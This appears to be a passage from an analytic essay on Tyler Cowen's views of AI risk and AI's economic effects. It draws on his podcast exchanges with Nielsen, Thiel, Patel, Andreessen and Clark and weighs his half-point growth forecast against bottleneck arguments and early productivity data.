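Nielsen and Thiel were responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly good or mixed ones, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had required only some metal, glass and a battery instead of scarce uranium or plutonium.

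Cowen asked Nielsen the same question in terms of the price of a weapon. If $50,000 buys a nuclear weapon that can make a mid-sized city uninhabitable for decades, he said, "we're done for", while at $10 billion the world may be fairly safe. He called falling cost his fundamental worry, with or without AI. Nielsen agreed that cheap weapons would be destabilising, but he worried more about biology and computer security. He expected the treaty against nuclear proliferation, which controls the materials for a bomb, to hold for many more decades. Cowen compared the treaty to the League of Nations and said it would fail once the cost was low.

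Cowen then asked whether a vulnerable world means near-universal surveillance. Nielsen replied, "Unfortunately, I think probably yes." If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 80.

Nielsen accepted that the surveillance system would itself become a major vulnerability, but he wouldn't permanently ban universal surveillance even if he could, because courts depend on knowing what happened. Cowen argued that people need some room to break laws and misbehave, because this limits the watchers' power. In response, Nielsen proposed setting powerful institutions against each other, as James Madison wanted, though he wasn't sure the United States could do this well.

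Thiel finds the efforts to prevent a catastrophe at least as frightening as the catastrophe itself. He said on Conversations with Tyler that when people list existential risks, they should include a totalitarian world government. He compared this to the Bible, saying Christians are supposed to worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, who comes first. Thiel's two favourite novels about the Antichrist, both from before the First World War, never properly explain how the Antichrist takes over the world. Thiel thinks this has been easy to explain since 1945, because the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to prevent it. When an audience member asked whether AI would destroy humanity, Thiel said he was much more worried about the people trying to stop AI, since a force strong enough to do that could probably destroy the world too.

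He gave Bostrom's paper as an example. He said Bostrom wants to stop AI risk by changing the culture so that nobody has heterodox ideas, then adding global government, effective policing and control of computing power. This is partly fair. Bostrom does argue that stabilising a vulnerable world would require very effective policing and global governance, and he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, whose recordings AI would check for signs of danger. But Bostrom writes about technology in general, and controlling computing power isn't among his four proposed remedies. He doubts that changing people's motives could be enough, because a few dangerous people would remain. He also warns that surveillance could help a despot, and he doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

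Thiel and Nielsen both think that a government able to prevent every catastrophe would be dangerous. Nielsen hopes that checks and balances can control such a government, while Thiel would rather live with the risk of catastrophe. But Thiel never said what he would do about a bomb that costs $50,000, so he hasn't really refuted Bostrom.

Cowen told Thiel that a collapse into "disorderly feudalism" was a much greater risk than world government, since it is hard to imagine China taking over India or any one power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that people had also expected chaos after September 11, 2001, but got the Patriot Act and close monitoring of money instead. His example is good evidence that fear can expand state power, but much weaker evidence for a world state, because those powers belong to national governments that still compete with each other.

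Cowen's alternative is that the West and its allies will somehow muddle through, and he asked Thiel which variables would show whether they were doing so. Thiel said it wasn't really an empirical question. He thinks people who expect to muddle through stop thinking, and he blames this attitude for how slowly the West noticed that China wasn't developing as hoped. Cowen's $50,000 bomb is also a problem for muddling through, since a civilisation that has survived so far may not survive once destruction becomes cheap.

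Thiel compared effective altruists and Bay Area rationalists to Calvinists, who believe that sin has corrupted human reason and that God has already decided who will be saved. He thinks rationalists have a similar distrust of the mind, since they hope at most to become a little less wrong, and he associates p(doom) with treating the future as already decided. The comparison has some merit on distrust of reason but fails on predestination, because giving a probability of doom doesn't imply that the outcome is fixed, and people who publish a high p(doom) are usually trying to persuade others to reduce the risk. Thiel's own fear of them also assumes that they could change history.

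### Cowen on AI risk, and why he wants pessimists to short the market

Cowen gave his own view of AI in a March 2023 *Marginal Revolution* essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He argued that people in rich countries had seen little radical technological change since the Second World War, and that this period was ending. Nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted their consequences, and he thought nobody could do much better with AI. He called extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He thought long discussions of the future tend to become too gloomy because it is easier to describe how things might be destroyed than how people will adapt. He wanted America to go ahead with AI because he thought stasis was impossible and China would continue regardless.

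Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He accused Cowen of reasoning that because the outcome is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander is right that if nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can say the chance of disaster is small. Cowen's better argument is that the results of a pause are also unpredictable and could include a Chinese lead, so uncertainty doesn't automatically favour pausing.

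Cowen has also repeatedly asked AI pessimists whether they are short the market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in order to profit by buying them back later if the price falls. If AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, companies are worth much less than investors think, so a confident pessimist ought to bet against them. Cowen suspects that people who don't bet don't fully believe what they say. He takes calm markets as a further sign that investors who are paid to look for danger don't see this one.

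The obvious reply is that the profit from a short is useless if everyone is dead, so the bet helps only if prices fall well before then, perhaps because a smaller disaster frightens investors. Many pessimists also expect AI to make companies extremely profitable until shortly before the catastrophe, so a short could lose money for years. If shares rise 8 percent a year, someone who shorts $100 of them has lost about $116 after ten years, and would probably have had to close the bet long before that. Options that pay out in a crash limit the loss, but the buyer has to keep buying new ones.

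Someone who expects the world to end could spend her savings now. But someone who puts p(doom) at 10 percent still has a 90 percent chance of needing a pension, so Cowen can learn very little about her sincerity from the fact that she saves.

Silver had made a similar point to Cowen about bets on prediction markets that take a long time to pay out. The stock market is much bigger, but that doesn't help if no one could collect on a correct bet on extinction. Cowen's challenge works better against people who predict an economic crash or a visible series of disasters, because they would be alive to collect.

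Pessimists who ignored the challenge benefited financially, because by the end of 2024 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was nearly 50 percent higher than on the day of Cowen's essay. The rise doesn't show who is right about extinction, since Cowen and many of the pessimists expected AI to boom first.

Cowen has since written more about how AI will affect people if there is no catastrophe. In a May 2025 essay for *The Free Press*, he and Avital Balwit, who works at the AI company Anthropic, predicted a profound identity crisis as AI surpasses people at the intellectual work on which many base their self-respect.

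## What did Cowen expect AI to do to the economy?

Cowen expected AI to change the world enormously over several decades while adding only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. These expectations are compatible because small differences in growth compound. His reasons for doubting that growth will explode are good, but they don't support the half-point figure specifically, and several economists who reason much as he does expect a larger boost.

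In the 2024 year-end retrospective of Conversations with Tyler, a listener asked Cowen how his older ideas had held up. Cowen thought the Great Stagnation had been real, but AI and biomedical science had ended it a few years earlier. He was judging by inventions, such as OpenAI's o1 pro model. Growth has changed much less. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article in The Nightly, puts US growth in 2025 at 2.2 percent, the figure Cowen gives as the usual average.

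He also wanted more credit for *Average Is Over* (2013), where he predicted that AI would be the next big thing and that success would depend on how well people worked with it. That was a good call nine years before ChatGPT. But he also predicted in the book that a prosperous minority would pull away from everyone else, and in the retrospective he said we don't know yet whether AI will raise or lower income inequality.

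### Half a percentage point a year

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen's best guess was that advanced AI would raise annual US growth by a quarter to half a percentage point. By the time he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2024, he had settled on half a point. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, repeated the figure and called it "very much a guess." In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he gave Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the same figure and said his upper bound for total growth was 5 percent.

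In the column's example, US income per head starts at nearly $80,000. After 50 years it would be about $215,000 at 2 percent growth and $275,000 at 2.5 percent. Over 30 years, the faster-growing economy ends up about 16 percent larger (1.025³⁰ ÷ 1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.16). The difference in the first year is only $400 a head, so Cowen could tell Patel both that AI would transform the world and that people wouldn't much notice it in any given year.

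Half a point also matters a lot to a government in debt. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026), a full point from AI would in theory solve America's debt problem, while Cowen's half point leaves the country in a precarious position.

He hasn't changed the estimate since 2024. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote, posted in June 2026, in which he still expects AI to raise growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. His opinion of the models has kept rising. In Conversations with Tyler (2025), he recalled calling OpenAI's o3 model AGI (artificial general intelligence), maybe tongue in cheek, though he also meant it. On his theory, better models needn't raise the estimate. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him arguing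 that the stronger AI gets, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold growth back. This makes the theory hard to test, since no improvement in AI alone would count against it.

### Why the slow parts of the economy matter

Cowen's argument starts with the institutions he thinks will use AI badly. He told Patel his guess was that government consumption makes up 18 percent of the US economy, healthcare almost 20 percent and education 6 or 7 percent, and that these sectors and nonprofits together make up half. Half is probably too high because the categories overlap: public schools count as government, and many hospitals are nonprofits. He thought replacing such institutions would take about 30 years. If half the economy keeps growing at 2 percent, the other half has to grow at 38 percent for the whole economy to grow at 20 percent.

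The slow half also tends to take a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease. The usual example is a string quartet, which needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day. When other workers become more productive and their pay rises, musicians' pay has to rise too to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive. If AI makes software very cheap, a larger share of spending will go to schools and hospitals, and further improvements in software will add less to total growth.

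Patel objected that AI could supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers, so a shortage of labour would no longer push up wages. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. Production needs several things at once, so when intelligence becomes abundant, something else limits output, perhaps energy, data, regulation or colleagues who hate AI. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, he said, although the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce.

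Cowen's favourite example of a bottleneck is drug development. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years, and that trials and approval take eight. Even an AI that found drugs instantly would only cut the total from twelve years to eight. Cowen raised this problem in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), asking what happens to the US drug regulator if discovery triples. Andreessen answered that the regulator should use AI too. His reply is fair for paperwork and applies to many of Cowen's bottlenecks, but reading applications faster can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

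Cowen's 2025 post also uses the O-ring model, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, one weak step can ruin the whole product. If nine steps each work 99 percent of the time and the tenth works half the time, the whole process succeeds 46 percent of the time. Making the first nine perfect raises that only to 50 percent. Cowen expects people to be the weak step, and thinks much of the extra intelligence of a better AI model will be wasted on them.

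These arguments are persuasive against growth of 20 percent, but they don't imply a figure as low as half a point. Suppose the fast and slow halves of an economy each employ half the workers, and people want the two halves' products in fixed proportions. If AI did all the work in the fast half and the workers moved to the slow half, total output would double. Over 30 years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, even if AI never improved the slow half. Cowen's half a point a year compounds to about 16 percent over the same period, which would require AI to take over only about 14 percent of all work, beyond the automation that would have happened anyway. He must therefore be assuming that AI spreads very slowly even where it works well, or that displaced workers are slow to find useful jobs.

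Both are possible. Cowen points out that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and he expects AI to be faster.

Cowen gave bottlenecks less weight when he discussed children. He argued that AI digests would soon cut their screen time, which assumed that children would adopt a more efficient tool once they had it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media* (2024), Haidt answered with an experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues. As Haidt remembered it, students wanted about $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram on their own, but most would have paid to leave if nearly everyone at their school left too. They stay because their classmates do, so a digest that helps them read faster doesn't solve the problem. Haidt was in effect making Cowen's own argument that abundant intelligence does little when something else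 is the obstacle.

### The case for much faster growth

People who expect explosive growth usually think of AI as a huge new population of workers and researchers. Patel asked how a billion or more extra people, as clever and conscientious as the best people alive today, could make so little difference. More researchers produce more ideas, and everyone can use them. He added that a farmer in 2000 BC would have found 2 percent growth as implausible as 20 percent seems now.

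Cowen doubted that the number of people matters so much for growth. In 2023 he had written that the rise of South Korea, China and India brought an enormous amount of talent into the world economy, yet US growth was higher in the 1960s. Renaissance Florence achieved a great deal with about 60,000 people. He told Patel that even doubling the world's population might not noticeably raise growth. The evidence from Asia is weaker than it looks, because American growth might have slowed further without the added talent.

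Cowen also relied on markets and experts. He said interest rates and share prices looked normal, and he makes the same argument when he asks AI pessimists to short the market. The expert he named was Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford who wasn't predicting very rapid growth either. But when Patel pointed out that Jones's model implies explosive growth if the population becomes ten times larger, Cowen rejected the model as too dependent on one factor. Cowen can reasonably accept Jones's forecast while rejecting his model, but the forecast then gives Cowen's view weaker support.

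Patel's best historical example was China, which grew by about 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. A poor country can copy machines and methods that already exist, while a rich one has to invent new ones, test them and persuade people to accept them. Patel answered that our descendants may think us as poor as the Chinese were then, which would mean we have a lot of room to grow, though we would still have no richer country to copy.

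Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. In Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the economist Nick Bloom contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.5 percent in total over a decade. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also cite the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30 percent a year is possible. Moll and Imas believe AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They treat 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. The table shows how much an economy would grow if each rate lasted ten years.

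| Forecast | Growth per year | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 1.22 |
| Acemoglu | About 2.05% | 1.23 |
| Cowen | 2.5% | 1.28 |
| Clark | 3–5% | 1.34–1.63 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.48–1.63 |
| Amodei | 10–20% | 2.6–6.2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 13.8 |

Cowen told Clark that he hears forecasts of 20 and 30 percent all the time and finds them absurd. Clark agreed they were too high, for similar reasons. He said whenever AI researchers move from the digital world to the physical one, they meet thousands of small problems that add up, as with self-driving cars. He also admitted he had consistently underestimated AI.

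Jones (2026) has since developed the bottleneck idea himself in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Slow tasks still done by people hold back fast tasks done by machines, so AI's effect may take decades to arrive. But if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, growth could exceed 5 percent, Cowen's upper bound. Jones joined Anthropic at the end of June 2026, after finishing the paper.

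Cowen's figure isn't an outlier among economists. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) reports OECD estimates that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if adoption is slow and 1.3 if it is fast. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) lists Anthropic's three scenarios for annual growth as 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent. The lowest is close to Cowen's forecast. Unemployment is 12 percent in the 15.4 percent scenario, so fast growth wouldn't necessarily be good for everyone.

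### Jobs, inequality and market power

Andreessen told Cowen that AI won't destroy all the jobs because the law won't allow it. Many jobs require a licence, and he worried that doctors' licensing rules and teachers' unions would in effect outlaw AI healthcare and AI education. He thinks stagnation is a choice. He would regulate particular uses of AI under existing law, leave the technology itself alone, and build a thousand nuclear power stations, as Richard Nixon once proposed. Licensing rules may protect doctors' jobs, but most workers, including most programmers, don't need a licence.

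Cowen was sympathetic to protecting jobs when he talked to Clark. He suggested that laws like those that protect jobs in medicine and law might preserve half of today's jobs, with AI doing most of the hard work, and that this could be the best politically possible outcome. He compared this arrangement to a welfare state that makes people willing to accept free trade. He also said that academics already take great pride in research that nobody reads. Clark doubted that people would find enough meaning in jobs that existed only because a law protected them.

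On inequality, Andreessen cited unnamed studies in which AI helped average workers more than highly skilled ones. If that holds generally, it counts against the bleaker half of *Average Is Over*. But AI could narrow the gap between two lawyers while widening the gap between lawyers and the owners of AI companies. It could also lower pay if many more people can do the work.

Thiel expected different people to lose. Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler whether people who live by writing and playing with ideas were "toast", and Thiel said that AI looked much worse for the "math people" than for the "word people". He based this partly on what people had told him about the Math Olympiad and partly on chess, which he had thought the best test of ability until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. He thought Silicon Valley was far too biased towards mathematical talent, and that medical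 schools were wrong to use calculus to weed out future surgeons. AI has become very good at mathematics, but it can also write, so word people have less reason for comfort than Thiel suggested.

Cowen asked Thiel whether a good gardener's or carpenter's wages might rise fivefold, but Thiel wouldn't guess. He thought AI would probably increase both GDP and inequality to some extent, and wanted people to ask how much it would increase each. He was also uneasy about AI's returns to scale, which might be large enough to save even San Francisco.

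Cowen asked Nielsen about the same problem in Conversations with Tyler's *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility* (2024). Cowen said the AI industry might be as competitive as fast food, or a few companies might dominate it. One company might use its own AI to speed up its research and stay ahead forever, or someone might control all the chips. Nielsen said people who knew more than he did all pointed to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Others had found it surprisingly hard to do this at scale. Cowen asked whether they should bet on the Netherlands, and Nielsen said probably yes.

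This fits the bottleneck argument, since whoever owns the scarce input can charge the most. By March 2025 Cowen counted at least six companies making leading language models, and he cited the economist Vernon Smith's argument that six competitors behave much like a perfectly competitive market. If that is right, customers will get most of the benefit from cheaper models, while suppliers further up the chain can keep their prices high.

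### Evidence so far

Cowen's own show is a small example of a human bottleneck. He made 36 episodes in 2025, up from 30, and said language models had made this possible by speeding up his research. But his producer, Holmes, hadn't found AI transformational, and Cowen still spent four or five months and read about 30 books to prepare for an interview with a scholar of Buddhism.

AI has so far had only a small effect on US productivity, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They judge that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Prices have risen for memory chips and other things data centres need, so ASML isn't the only supplier at a bottleneck.

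The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, is more optimistic. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the ten-year average. He thinks new technologies follow a J-curve, in which companies spend years reorganising before they see the gains. His calculation used GDP growth of 3.7 percent, but the *Economist* article gives 2.2 percent for the year and an annual rate of 1.4 percent for its last quarter.

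Higher productivity needn't come from AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* says that output grew about as fast as it had before the pandemic, while growth in labour slowed by about 1.3 points a year. Firms produced more per hour mainly because they were adding fewer hours. Building data centres also raises GDP without making anyone more productive. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 points to growth in 2025, though economists at Goldman Sachs think imports cancelled this out. Morningstar's estimate is close to Cowen's half point, but it doesn't confirm his forecast, which was about what people would do with AI.

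It may take decades to find out whether Cowen is right. If growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, it would take about 36 years of data for a half-point rise in the average to reach twice its standard error. Economists can study particular industries in the meantime, but they can't yet use national figures to distinguish Cowen's forecast from Acemoglu's. A few years of data would be enough to test Amodei's forecast.
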